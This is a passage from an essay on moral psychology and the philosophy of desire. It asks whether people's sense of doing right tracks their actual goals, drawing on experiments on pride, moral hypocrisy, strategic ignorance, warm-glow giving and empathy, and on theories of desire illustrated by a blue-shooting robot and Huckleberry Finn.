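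Approval Reward would produce something close to Smith's desire to be praiseworthy. The donor's imagined friend can know everything she knows, so the thought that he would take back unearned praise if he found out may spoil it for her. But Smith denied that the love of praiseworthiness comes entirely from the love of praise. He thought that people judge themselves by imagining an impartial and well-informed spectator, who could condemn something all their friends applaud. The friends in Byrnes's account keep their actual tastes, including in jeans. Smith can therefore more easily explain how someone could feel she is doing right while believing that everyone she admires is mistaken. Byrnes would probably reply that she must admire someone else, perhaps a historical figure.

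Byrnes could be right without the admiration hypothesis about the donor being true. *Social drives 1* describes a desire as a concept that comes to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. If the donor was thinking about patients recovering when the approval came, she learned to want their recovery. Similarly, Byrnes thinks that when he brings a friend good news, he is drawn to her being happy to hear it, and that her liking him more afterwards is incidental, though he concedes that the two descriptions predict nearly the same behaviour.

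On this reading, approval sustains the donor's concern without being its purpose, just as coal powers William James's ship without being the reason for the voyage. But Byrnes also holds that desires fade once they stop predicting reward. On that account, if everyone the donor admired came to despise charity, she would gradually care less about the patients, even if she now wants them to recover for their own sake.

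### Are the admirable motives real?

Other theorists agree that people see their own motives in a flattering light but explain it differently. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved a capacity to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel wrote in 2011 that self-deception helps because people who know they are lying may look nervous and have to work to keep their story straight. For example, a man who gives to charity for status will be more convincing if he believes he gives to help the poor. Byrnes rejects this explanation because he finds a special instinct for self-deception implausible given what is known about the brain.

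Byrnes also rejects his earlier explanation of people's flattering self-image, which was motivated reasoning. He used to think that people look for reasons to believe they have an admirable character because they would like to have one. He still traces the self-image to approval, but he no longer thinks that people need to argue themselves into it.

The theories differ on how far to trust what the man who likes reading and walking says about himself. Suppose he lives among people who admire walking. If he is deceiving himself or thinking wishfully, he likely believes something false, for example that he loves walking more than he does. On Byrnes's account, he may have no false belief about what he wants. He knows he wants both to read and to walk, but he counts only the desire to walk as his own. "What I really want is to walk more" would then be a sincere report of an actual desire, but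 a poor guide to how he will spend the evening.

In principle, researchers could tell these theories apart. If people deceive themselves to deceive others, their self-image should be most inflated when they have someone to persuade and something to gain. If they are engaged in wishful thinking, clear evidence should limit how much they inflate it. If Byrnes is right, their self-image should follow the tastes of the people they admire, even in private and with nothing at stake. All three could also be true of the same person. Byrnes bases his preference for his own account on how he thinks the brain works, not on an experiment comparing the three.

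### Pride in twenty-five situations

The nearest thing to systematic evidence comes from research on pride. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, argue that pride evolved to help people decide which acts are worth the effort. A forager who brings home food gains the food, and she also gains the regard of those who see that she is good at finding it. On their theory, the pride she feels in advance is an estimate of that extra gain:

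value of an act = direct payoff + expected gain in others' regard

If the sense of doing right follows what other people would admire, the pride an act inspires should match how highly others would think of someone who did it. Researchers wrote 25 short scenarios, such as being trustworthy, having many unique skills or being physically attractive, and gave them to 1,348 people in 16 countries. Some participants rated how much pride they would feel in each situation. Others rated how positively they would view someone of their own age and sex in that situation. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so nobody could make their own answers match.

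Within each country, average ratings of pride and regard were strongly correlated, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.90 and a mean of 0.82. Pride in one country also correlated with regard in the others, with a mean of 0.75. A further study used scenarios chosen because Americans and Indians might value them differently. Where the two countries did disagree, pride no longer followed the foreign audience's ratings, as we would expect if pride depends on the people around us.

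Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, repeated the test in ten communities. The correlation between pride and others' regard averaged 0.66 within a community and only 0.29 between communities. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, registered their analysis in advance and found a correlation of 0.90 among 81 students in Hawaii. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated generosity 6.36 for regard and 5.92 for pride, and being the tallest of one's friends 3.76 for regard and 2.74 for pride. Pride also seems to go with motives to act. Sznycer and Cohen (2021), in *How pride works*, report that the more highly others rated an achievement, the keener people in the United States and India said they would be to tell others about it and to demand better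 treatment because of it.

The finding is solid, but it has more than one possible explanation. Cohen and colleagues point out that most participants have never won a marathon, so when asked how proud they would be, they may have imagined someone else winning one and reported what they thought of that person. The two groups would then have answered the same question, and the correlation would show only that people agree about what is impressive. Even participants who did imagine their own pride may not have been predicting anyone's opinion. Someone who thinks generosity is good will use the same standard to admire it in others and be proud of it in herself. People in the same country share many standards, so this would also explain why pride followed the local audience when Americans and Indians disagreed.

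Feelings can also correlate highly with other people's judgments without matching them in strength. Cohen and colleagues tested shame too, and found a correlation of 0.73 between how ashamed people would be and how badly others would think of them. But participants rated their shame at being permanently disfigured in an accident at 5.14, while those asked to judge a disfigured person rated their negative view at 1.59. If shame is a forecast of other people's contempt, the forecast is much too high in this case.

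Pride is also different from the sense of doing right. The students in Hawaii said they would be moderately proud to look ten years younger than they were, but presumably none of them thought that looking younger was doing right. Pride may not even be the only pleasant feeling that depends on what other people admire. In the American and Indian samples, Sznycer and colleagues found that excitement and amusement matched other people's regard much less well than pride did, but in India happiness matched it almost as well, at 0.76 against 0.77 for pride. These studies make it likely that the donor would be proud of giving roughly to the extent that people around her admire it. They don't show that her sense of doing right also depends on their admiration, or that she would lose it if her friends changed their minds.

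### What would count against Approval Reward

Byrnes argues mainly from everyday observation, and other explanations often fit his observations too. For example, he notes that people tend to be suspicious of anyone who says he took a highly paid job to give the money away, and assume he wants the perks. Byrnes says the practice has become more common over the past decade, and suggests this is because there is now a community that admires it. But that community also publicised and argued for the idea, so some people may have taken it up because the arguments persuaded them.

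Byrnes claims that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually enjoying immediate pride in the plan. One reader of his essays objected that if Approval Reward can explain this, it can be stretched to cover a great deal of behaviour that has simpler explanations. Even people who defy convention don't count against the theory, because Byrnes says they almost certainly got their norms from somewhere else, such as a film character, or from an admired ideal of being unique.

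A commenter on *Social drives 1* raised the case of people who feel guilty about something they are sure nobody will discover. Byrnes replied that people can be sure of this and still react as though someone might find out, much as a man sitting on a sealed box can be anxious about the spider inside. The commenter then suggested experiments, including one on whether performers have worse stage fright when more of the audience is looking at them. Byrnes doubted that they would settle much. If people who looked at the audience's eyes more had more stage fright, he could say that eye contact causes it, and if they had less, he could say that frightened people look away. He acknowledged the risk of telling stories after the fact, and said that it is hard enough to find even one hypothesis that fits everything known about the brain and everyday life. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory,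 but a result he could have explained either way is not evidence for the theory.

Byrnes also proposes a separate Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant when people we like seem happy and unpleasant when they suffer, whether or not they are thinking about us. He thinks this and Approval Reward are probably the two most important sources of people's moral intuitions. So even on his theory, the sense of doing right does not depend only on what other people would admire. The donor could feel right about giving because thinking about sick people distresses her and thinking about their recovery relieves her.

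Having both rewards makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Byrnes can explain public help by approval, and secret help by sympathy or imagined approval. He suggests telling the two rewards apart by how the helper feels afterward. Sympathy should only relieve her distress and return her to her usual mood, so if she feels better than usual, the extra pleasure comes from approval. By this reasoning, most of the donor's glow would come from approval. But Butler's argument about appetite implies that a donor who wanted only for the patients to recover might also end up happier than before.

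Some observations would still count against Byrnes's account of where endorsed desires come from, provided that researchers decided in advance whose admiration mattered. A university could assign new students to halls of residence at random, and researchers could ask them at the start, and again a year later, whom they admired, what they enjoyed doing and which desires they regarded as really their own. If Byrnes is right, the desires they regard as their own should move towards what the people they have come to admire think well of, even where what they enjoy has not changed. It would count against his account if those desires stayed the same, or changed only when the students' enjoyment did. Random assignment matters because people also choose friends who already share their values.

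Byrnes believes that sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward but feel hunger and similar drives as strongly as anyone else. If so, they should distinguish much less sharply between desires they endorse and mere urges. If they distinguish as sharply as other people do, and sort the same desires into each group, the distinction must come from something other than Approval Reward.

The donor could try a smaller test. Suppose a friend she admires praises a charity she has been unsure about, and giving to it now feels more clearly right. His approval may have made it feel right, or she may have taken his opinion as evidence that the charity does good. Suppose she then learns that he confused it with another charity with a similar name, and that he will go on admiring her for supporting it because nobody is going to correct him. She still has his approval, but it is no longer evidence about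 the charity. If her new confidence disappears, she was treating his praise as information. If the gift still feels more right than it did before he spoke, his admiration is probably affecting the feeling directly.

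## Do people who feel they are acting morally pursue the good they name?

Adam Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it, but the two desires usually lead to the same act. An experiment that separates them has to let people appear moral, at least to themselves, without helping anyone else. The psychologist Daniel Batson designed such an experiment using a coin flip.

### A coin that nearly always favoured the person flipping it

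Batson and his colleagues asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task was dull, and the other was easy and could earn a raffle ticket with a chance of winning $30. Each student chose alone, and the stranger would never find out that another participant had decided. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports that 16 of the first 20 students took the better task. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that these students did not see their choice as especially moral, rating it 4.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who took the dull task rated theirs 8.4.

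The experimenters also told the next group that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and they left a coin in the room. Ten of 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would give at least nine of ten students the better task only about 1% of the time, so some had probably ignored the result or flipped again. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task. The stranger did equally badly either way, but students who took the better task after flipping rated their conduct at 7.11, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56.

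Flipping the coin let students describe their choice as fair, and they seem to have judged themselves by that description. However, students chose whether to flip, so those who flipped and those who didn't may have differed from the start. Some who flipped had also won honestly and had good reason to feel good, but Batson, Thompson and Chen found no sign that these students explained the high ratings. By secretly watching, researchers could identify the students who flipped the coin and then ignored the result. Oddly, these students rated themselves higher than students who took the better task without flipping (5.56 compared with 3.89), although 5.56 is only just above the middle of the scale.

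In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that students misread the coin, for example by deciding only after the flip which side meant what, but labelling the sides did not make the results any fairer. The other was that students avoided comparing their behaviour with what they thought was fair. To make this comparison harder to avoid, the experimenters put a mirror in the room, since earlier research had found that people cheat less when they can see themselves. With the mirror, the bias among those who flipped disappeared. Among those who didn't flip, the share who took the better task fell to 62%.

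When nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, students facing the mirror instead adjusted their standards to fit their conduct, and four of them said the most moral thing to do was to take the better task oneself. So if the donor examined herself more closely, she might bring her giving into line with her principles or adopt principles that suit how she already gives.

It is unclear how many of the cheats were deceiving themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports that people dividing money accepted a coin flip only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew their goal and were hiding it. Students in Batson's studies also cared about appearances. When they heard that the stranger would learn how they had divided the tasks, 80% used the coin, but they took the better task as often as before.

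Sie questions whether taking the better task was wrong. If two people kneel to pick up a shopper's groceries and spot an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it seems natural to give each an equal chance of it. But someone who sees it first has no such duty to a person who arrives a moment later. The student who gets to choose is a bit like the person who arrived first, and the experimenters' remark about fairness may have persuaded her that she and the stranger had equal claims. If so, when she called an equal chance the most moral option, she was saying what would be admirable, and may never have adopted it as a goal. She would then be less of a hypocrite, but what people call right would be a poor guide to their goals.

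### Choosing not to look

People can also protect their opinion of themselves by not finding out what they have done. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a game in which one player chooses between two payments and a stranger has to accept the result. There were two versions:

| Choice | Player gets | Stranger gets, version 1 | Stranger gets, version 2 |
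|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When players knew they were in version 1, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other players knew only their own payments. A coin flip had decided which version they were in, and they could click a button to find out for free. About half didn't click. Among the players in this group who were in version 1, only 37% chose B, and everyone who hadn't clicked chose A. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves.

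However, clicking a button takes a little effort, and people may feel less responsible for harm they cause by doing nothing. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Players had to open one, and even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Generous choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 people made choices, so each percentage comes from roughly nine people.

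*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% of people avoid the information and that generosity falls by 15.6 percentage points, well short of the 37 points in the original experiment. Caring more about the other player doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, selfish choices rose by about 21 points when players didn't know their partner's politics, and by about 32 points when they knew the partner supported their own party.

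The drop in generosity could come from bored players who ignore the button as well as from players looking for an excuse. Whatever her motive, a player who doesn't click has no reason to choose B, because A pays her a dollar more and is just as likely to be the better option for the stranger. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, used control conditions that removed any concern about looking selfish but kept the rest of the game much the same. With 6,421 participants, they found that this concern leads people to avoid information, but much less than one might have expected.

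Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, reached a similar conclusion by having the same people choose in several situations. When 878 participants divided money between themselves and a charity, the option to stay ignorant shifted about 12% of choices towards the selfish option. But it also shifted about 12% of choices when participants divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain, so some people may stay ignorant because they dislike weighing one good against another. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only 21% fully fitted the excuse explanation, in that they looked at the information in the other situations and had chosen generously when they had full information.

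People who choose ignorance can also be generous. In *First Show Me the Money*, Moradi and Nesterov hid the players' own payments from them. About a third chose not to look, and 85% of these picked the generous option. They may have been trying to avoid the temptation to be selfish, but they also had little reason to be selfish when they didn't know what generosity would cost them.

Suppose the donor has paid for thirty years without once reading the clinic's annual report. She may be avoiding news that would spoil the feeling of doing right, or she may find reports dull and assume that somebody else checks them. Her behavior would be stronger evidence against her stated goal if she said no when someone handed her the report and asked whether she wanted to read it. Fewer people stay ignorant when they have to refuse information outright. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance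 in a dictator game* (Yamamoto and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that 42% of players stayed ignorant when they had to press a button to learn the other player's payment, but only 25% did when they were asked whether they wanted to know and had to answer yes or no.

### When someone else gives first

The economist James Andreoni separated two things that a donor might get from giving. She might value the total amount the charity receives, whoever it comes from, or she might value her own gift. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he called the second benefit a "warm glow". We can write her utility as

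U(*x*, *G*, *g*)

where *x* is what she spends on herself, *G* is the total that everyone gives to the charity, and *g* is her own part of that total. Economists call her a pure altruist if only *x* and *G* matter to her. If only *x* and *g* matter, she gives purely for the warm glow. If all three do, she is an impure altruist.

A pure altruist and a warm-glow giver respond differently when someone else gives first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has $100 and that other people have given $20 to a charity. Let *x* be the money she keeps, *g* her own gift, and *G* the total given to the charity. The pure altruist's utility is 0.5 ln *x* + 0.5 ln *G*, so she wants half of the $120 available to go to the charity. Others have already given $20 of that $60, so she gives $40. The warm-glow giver's utility is 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln *g*, so she gives 40% of whatever she has, which is also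 $40.

| | Pure altruist gives | Warm-glow giver gives |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $40 | $40 |
| If a stranger gives another $10 | $35 | $40 |
| If the government instead taxes her $10 and gives it to the charity | $30 | $36 |

The tax doesn't change the total available, so the pure altruist still wants the charity to have $60 and cuts her gift by exactly what the government took. Economists call this complete crowding out. The warm-glow giver cuts her gift by only $4, because she feels a little poorer but gets no glow from government money.

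When governments spend more on a cause, real donations to it fall by much less than pure altruism predicts. Andreoni developed his model partly to explain this. Laboratory results vary more. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok gave one player $18 and another $2, or $15 and $5, and let the richer player share. Each dollar the experimenters moved to the poorer player reduced the richer player's gift by about 74 cents. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found that a tax either left donations unchanged or reduced them dollar for dollar, depending on how they described the tax.

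Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) point out that economists had built the model to predict incomplete crowding out, so finding it again was a weak test. *Why Do People Give?* derives a new prediction, that crowding out should shrink once other people have given a lot. At that point another dollar does less for the person in need, but a donor still gets a warm glow from her own gift, so warm glow should account for more of her giving.

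To test this, the experimenters paired each participant with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The Red Cross would use the participant's gift to buy the child books, and only the experimenters would pay for any others. Crowding out was 97% when the experimenters gave little and 82% when they gave a lot. This drop fits impure altruism, but the warm glow was weak. In the fitted model, its weight was on average less than a twentieth of altruism's. About 9% of participants gave only for the warm glow, and the rest were split roughly equally between pure and impure altruists.

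These participants behaved as though they mostly wanted the child to have books, which is good evidence against the idea that people give only to feel like givers. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues do not claim that the same holds for every charity, and a single child after a fire is probably a favourable case for finding altruism. The model also defines "altruism" more broadly than philosophy does. If a man gives because he can't bear the thought of the child without books and wants it to go away, the model counts him as a pure altruist, because anyone's gift would relieve him. "Warm glow" is just as broad, covering any reason for wanting the gift to be one's own, including guilt, social pressure or a belief that everyone should do their share.

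### What the pleasure is pleasure in

Joseph Butler's argument about food and stones implies that the donor could not be pleased to hear of a patient's recovery unless she already wanted the patient to recover. Even if we set aside Sober and Wilson's reply, the argument applies only to pleasure in the recovery itself.

Warm glow is pleasure in the act of giving, and a person can feel it without wanting anyone to recover. It might come from a wish to be generous, from years of receiving thank-you letters, or from Approval Reward, the response to imagined approval that Steven Byrnes proposes. It may not need any earlier desire, since people enjoy some things they never wanted, such as an unexpected smell of baking.

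The donor's good feeling could be pleasure in the patient's recovery, pleasure in giving, or both. If another donor pays for the treatment before she can, she should still be pleased if her pleasure was in the recovery, but mildly disappointed if it was in giving. In a 1988 study, Batson and colleagues let some participants expect to help a person and then told them that the person no longer needed help. Those who felt the most empathy were about as pleased as when they had helped the person themselves. We would expect this if they had wanted the person to be better off, although relief at no longer having to worry about her could produce much the same result.

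### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson had already tried to distinguish helping out of concern for someone from helping to relieve one's own distress. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1981, participants watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receiving painful electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. Some could leave after watching a little, while others had to keep watching if they didn't help. If people help to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can leave.

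Participants who felt little empathy for Elaine usually left when they could easily do so. Those who felt a lot of empathy usually offered to take her place even when leaving was easy. Batson argued that the ultimate goal of this second group was to relieve her need. He called the general claim, that empathy produces altruistic motivation, the empathy-altruism hypothesis.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues replied in 1987 that leaving the room stops people from seeing suffering but doesn't relieve their sadness. They argued that empathy makes people sad, and that people learn as they grow up that helping others improves their own mood. Under this explanation, called negative-state relief, empathic participants stay and help to cheer themselves up. To test this, the researchers gave some participants unexpected money or praise before asking for help, and empathy then led to less helping.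 They also convinced some participants that a drug had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping could not improve it, and empathy again had less effect.

Batson answered that money and praise might have distracted people from Elaine. In experiments published in 1989, he and his colleagues told some participants that they would soon have a mood-lifting experience whether or not they helped. Someone who helps only to feel better should then leave and wait for it. Empathic participants who expected the experience helped just as much as those who didn't, which is hard to explain if their goal was to relieve their own sadness.

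These experiments are good evidence against the two selfish explanations they were designed to test, but other selfish explanations remain. An empathic participant might expect to keep thinking about Elaine at home, so leaving would bring little relief. The participant might also help to avoid feeling guilty about leaving. Each experiment can make one selfish reward easier to get without helping, but a sceptic can then suggest another.

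Admiration is the reward that matters most for the donor. Yamamoto and Hashimoto recount an experiment in which participants could spend time with a lonely girl. Some knew others would see what they did, and some did not. Participants asked to imagine her feelings gave more time, and whether others would see made no significant difference. But a follow-up failed to reproduce the result, because the instructions to imagine someone's feelings didn't have the intended effect.

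Yamamoto and Hashimoto tried another way to arouse sympathy. They told half of their 200 participants that a partner had just lost most of his or her earnings. Some participants in each half could then divide more money without seeing what the partner would get. Of these, 62% chose not to see when the partner had lost money, and 60% when the partner had not. But participants reported no more sympathy for partners who had lost money, so the result is little evidence of what people do when they feel sympathy.

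One psychologist found both hypocrisy and altruism in his participants, but in quite different situations. The students with the coin knew almost nothing about the stranger, who stood to lose only a raffle ticket, while the people who offered to take Elaine's place had been watching her in pain. People may pursue the good they name mainly when they have the other person's need in view, and otherwise look after themselves and their self-image. If so, a donor who makes a monthly bank payment to people she never meets is closer to the students' situation, although a single visit to the clinic could put her in the position of the people who watched Elaine.

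### From a group to one person

Dana and colleagues compared two groups, and each person played under only one set of rules. If the groups were alike, at least half of those who chose fairly when they could see everything would have chosen selfishly if the stranger's payment had been hidden until they clicked. But nobody can tell which players these are, because a fair choice made with everything visible doesn't show what that player would have done with the payment hidden, or even whether she would have clicked to see it.

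Testing a person twice is not enough to establish their motives. In the study by tho Pesch and colleagues, 17% of participants chose generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they had the option not to look. But 3% did the reverse, which a wish for an excuse would not explain. They may have changed their minds between sessions or not paid much attention, and the same could be true of some of the 17%. A researcher would need many choices from each person to distinguish motives from such noise, but by then the person might have guessed the purpose of the test, and a donor who wanted to be admirable would know which answers to give.

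In the same study, 61% of participants were generous both times, and their motives are no easier to identify. They may have cared about the charity for its own sake, followed a rule about sharing, or wanted to be people who give even when they have an excuse not to.

A selfish choice doesn't reveal a person's terminal goals either. A player who takes the $6 without looking may still want the stranger to do well for the stranger's own sake, just not enough to click a button and perhaps give up a dollar. Terminal goals can be weak, and a bigger concern can outweigh even a strong one, as Yudkowsky's example of his sister and the black hole showed. But the player can no longer claim that the stranger's welfare mattered more to her in that game than a dollar and an easy conscience.

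## Which of an agent's motives counts as its actual goal?

In the charity study by tho Pesch and colleagues, some participants chose generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they had the option not to look. Suppose one of them says she wants the charity to do well. A psychologist who has seen both choices might say she really wants an easy conscience, while a friend might say she does want the charity to do well but gave in to temptation. The two can agree about everything she did and felt and still disagree about what makes something a person's goal. Introspection can be wrong about a goal only if something determines what the goal is, and philosophers' proposals for what determines it differ in how much error they allow.

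### What she would do

On the most widely held theory of desire, the donor wants the patients to recover if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will help them recover. The words "whatever she believes" exclude tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. By contrast, someone who wants tea will go to the kitchen, the shop or a neighbour, depending on where she thinks the tea is.

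Even this definition counts too much as wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and gets so nervous about it that he serves that way. He does what he believes will produce a double fault without wanting one. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems odd to say he wants the radios on.

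One response is to count an agent's reactions as well as her actions. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) treats desiring something as a disposition to act and react in a characteristic pattern. If the donor wants the patients to recover, we would expect her to pay, to be glad when the clinic reports good results, and to worry when it loses its doctor. If she fits only part of this pattern, for example by paying every month but feeling nothing when she hears news of the clinic, there may be no simple answer to whether she wants the patients to recover.

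On any view of this kind, the donor can be sincerely wrong about her goal, just as she can be wrong about how she would behave in a fire. Someone who has watched her for years might predict her behavior better than she can.

It is also unclear which situations count. A parent may be less ready to help a child when sleepy than when wide awake, but we wouldn't say that the parent wants the child's welfare less when sleepy. The way we ask people what they prefer can also change their answer. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, each worth about $4 on average, that differed in how much a player could win or lose. People tended to choose one bet, but when asked to name a price, they were often willing to pay more for the other. If the donor's preference between the patients' welfare and her friends' admiration reversed this easily, nothing would settle which she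 wanted more, and a confident answer either way would be mistaken.

### What teaches her

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defines wanting by its role in learning. The rule for cached values includes a term for reward but doesn't specify what counts as a reward, so that must depend on something about the learner. On Schroeder's theory, which he developed further with Nomy Arpaly, a person wants something for its own sake if perceiving it, or thinking that it is so, drives this kind of learning.

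Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the theory with Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain produces a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that, on this theory, Juan wants his partner to smile, probably because it is a sign of her approval, which he wants for its own sake. For the donor, the question would be whether news of a recovery produces this kind of signal in her brain, or only the thank-you letters do.

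On this theory, pleasure is an effect of the reward system and only a fallible sign of desire. According to Pober, Schroeder thinks pleasure reflects *changes* in how much reward a person expects. A payment that goes exactly as the donor expected might then give her little pleasure, even though she wants its result as much as ever. The theory also has the strange consequence that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or ever doing anything to get one, if sunny days drove its learning. Schroeder accepts this because he thinks desire is whatever turns out to underlie its familiar signs, which may sometimes be missing.

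If this is what goals are, people could be badly wrong about theirs. Pober describes Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he adored as a child, but he finds it too sweet when he bites into it. Since the frog legs reward Marge and the chocolate doesn't reward Homer, the theory seems to imply that she wanted the frog legs and he didn't want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge wanted a certain kind of taste and didn't know that frog legs had it. Pober accepts that they could say this, but thinks it still attributes to Marge a desire she lacked and denies Homer one he had.

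Pober proposes that people want what their reward system *predicts* will be rewarding. On this view, Homer did want the chocolate, and Marge came to want frog legs only after she had tasted them. His main argument is that a desire has to get someone moving before she has the thing she wants, but the brain registers the reward only once she has it. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because, they argued, predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober sees no good reason why a desire shouldn't represent the world in this way.

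The change makes introspection more useful. A watering mouth is a conscious sign of what the reward system predicts, so Homer had evidence of his desire before he took a bite. But Pober distinguishes such predictions from beliefs. The donor may firmly believe that a patient's recovery would delight her even if her reward system doesn't predict that it would. Neither theory gives her an easy way to check. Pober also notes that neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain structures Schroeder identified compute reward.

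### What she wants to want

These accounts also differ on addiction. Heavy drug use makes the brain predict more reward than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that the addict acts on a faulty prediction rather than on what he wants for its own sake, whereas Pober identifies the desire with the prediction.

Harry Frankfurt had approached addiction differently in 1971, by asking what the addict thinks of his own craving. One of his addicts hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stop. Another has the same craving and is content with it. Frankfurt was explaining free will and personhood, but his idea also suggests an account of goals, on which a person's actual goal is the desire she wants to act on. On this account, the first addict can truthfully say "What I really want is to stop", however often he takes the drug. The participant who gave generously only when she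 could see everything could likewise be right that she wants the charity to do well.

This account makes people much better judges of their goals, since they presumably know more about which desires they approve of than about what they would do in a crisis. But they may approve of a desire because it helps them get something else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most desires about desires are instrumental in this way. Someone woken by a drunk may want not to act on his urge to shout because the drunk might throw rocks at his window. Similarly, the donor may want to be moved by concern for the patients because she would like people to think well of her. If Steven Byrnes is right that endorsed desires follow social approval, cases like hers would be common.

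The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should determine what the person really wants. Frankfurt later answered that it depends on whether she is wholehearted, meaning she has no unresolved conflict about which desire to side with. This helps with the contented addict, but the addict who hates his craving seems to be in conflict by definition.

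Scott Alexander proposes a test using imaginary buttons. He is on a diet and feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. If the cookie were still in the shop, he would feel no urge to press a button that put it in his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed his urge to eat it. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse to press one that removed the ambition. Alexander concludes that the boy's ambition is a real preference and his own desire for the cookie is only an urge.

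The test combines two accounts, because it uses what a person would *do* as evidence of what he endorses. It also misclassifies some goals. A man in love with his brother's wife might gladly press a button that would end his love, but until he pressed it he would still want her company for its own sake.

### A robot without a goal

Alexander had already used a robot to argue that something can look as if it has a goal when it has none. The robot moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. Anyone watching would say it is trying to eliminate all blue objects. But if someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, it fires at the hologram and ignores the grey projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it doesn't resist, and then it shoots at yellow objects.

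Alexander then gives the robot a human-level mind that can't read the program and has to learn about itself by watching what the robot does. This mind might conclude that it is on a mission to destroy blue objects. When the lens goes on, it would be ashamed of shooting yellow ones and wonder why it had lost the will to pursue its mission. In Alexander's view, it would be wrong to attribute any goal to the robot, which only carries out its program.

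Some of his readers objected that a goal doesn't disappear when we learn the mechanism behind it. A thermostat is a simple mechanism, and it keeps a room at a steady temperature. This is a fair objection to the idea that a program can't have goals, but the reason to doubt that the robot's goal is to reduce blue is how it behaves. When firing the laser stops reducing the amount of blue in the world, the robot keeps firing and doesn't try anything else. We could say that its goal is to shoot at whatever looks blue to its camera, but that only restates the program.

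The hologram case resembles the outcome devaluation tests, in which people mostly stopped working for rewards that had become worthless. The robot's intelligent half could learn all about holograms without changing where the laser pointed, whereas what people learn usually changes what they do. But people in those tests didn't stop completely, and everyone surely does some things as the robot does, such as reaching for a light switch during a power cut. Someone who explains this by saying "I wanted some light" may be making the same kind of mistake as the robot.

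So the robot is a good model of some acts, but not of a whole person. If the clinic closed and the donor looked for another one that treats the same illness, she would be looking for a new way to get the same result, which the robot can't do. If she kept paying the clinic even though she knew it had closed, her payments would look more like the robot's laser.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, a woman who never harmed Huck. His conscience torments him until he decides to turn Jim in, and at once he feels happy and "light as a feather". He sets off in a canoe to do it, but when two men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black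 or white, he says white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his lack of courage.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, by which he means one "whose principles I deeply disapprove of". Huck's principles all favour giving Jim up, and only his feelings oppose it. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) points out that Bennett thinks the victory of sympathy may be good but is also a victory of irrationality over reason. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, whose sense of doing right also favoured the worse act. Himmler admitted that mass murder was hard on his men's feelings and praised them for overcoming those feelings.

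Arpaly thinks Bennett gives Huck too little credit. Huck has spent a long time talking with Jim and relying on him, and in her view this has led Huck to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts it into words. His reluctance to hand Jim over is then a response to the fact that makes doing so wrong. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, explains Arpaly's general view that an act deserves moral credit when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, even if the agent doesn't think of them as moral reasons.

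The accounts of goals give quite different verdicts on Huck:

| What settles his goal | His goal when the men stop him | His explanation that he wanted to do right but lacked courage |
|---|---|---|
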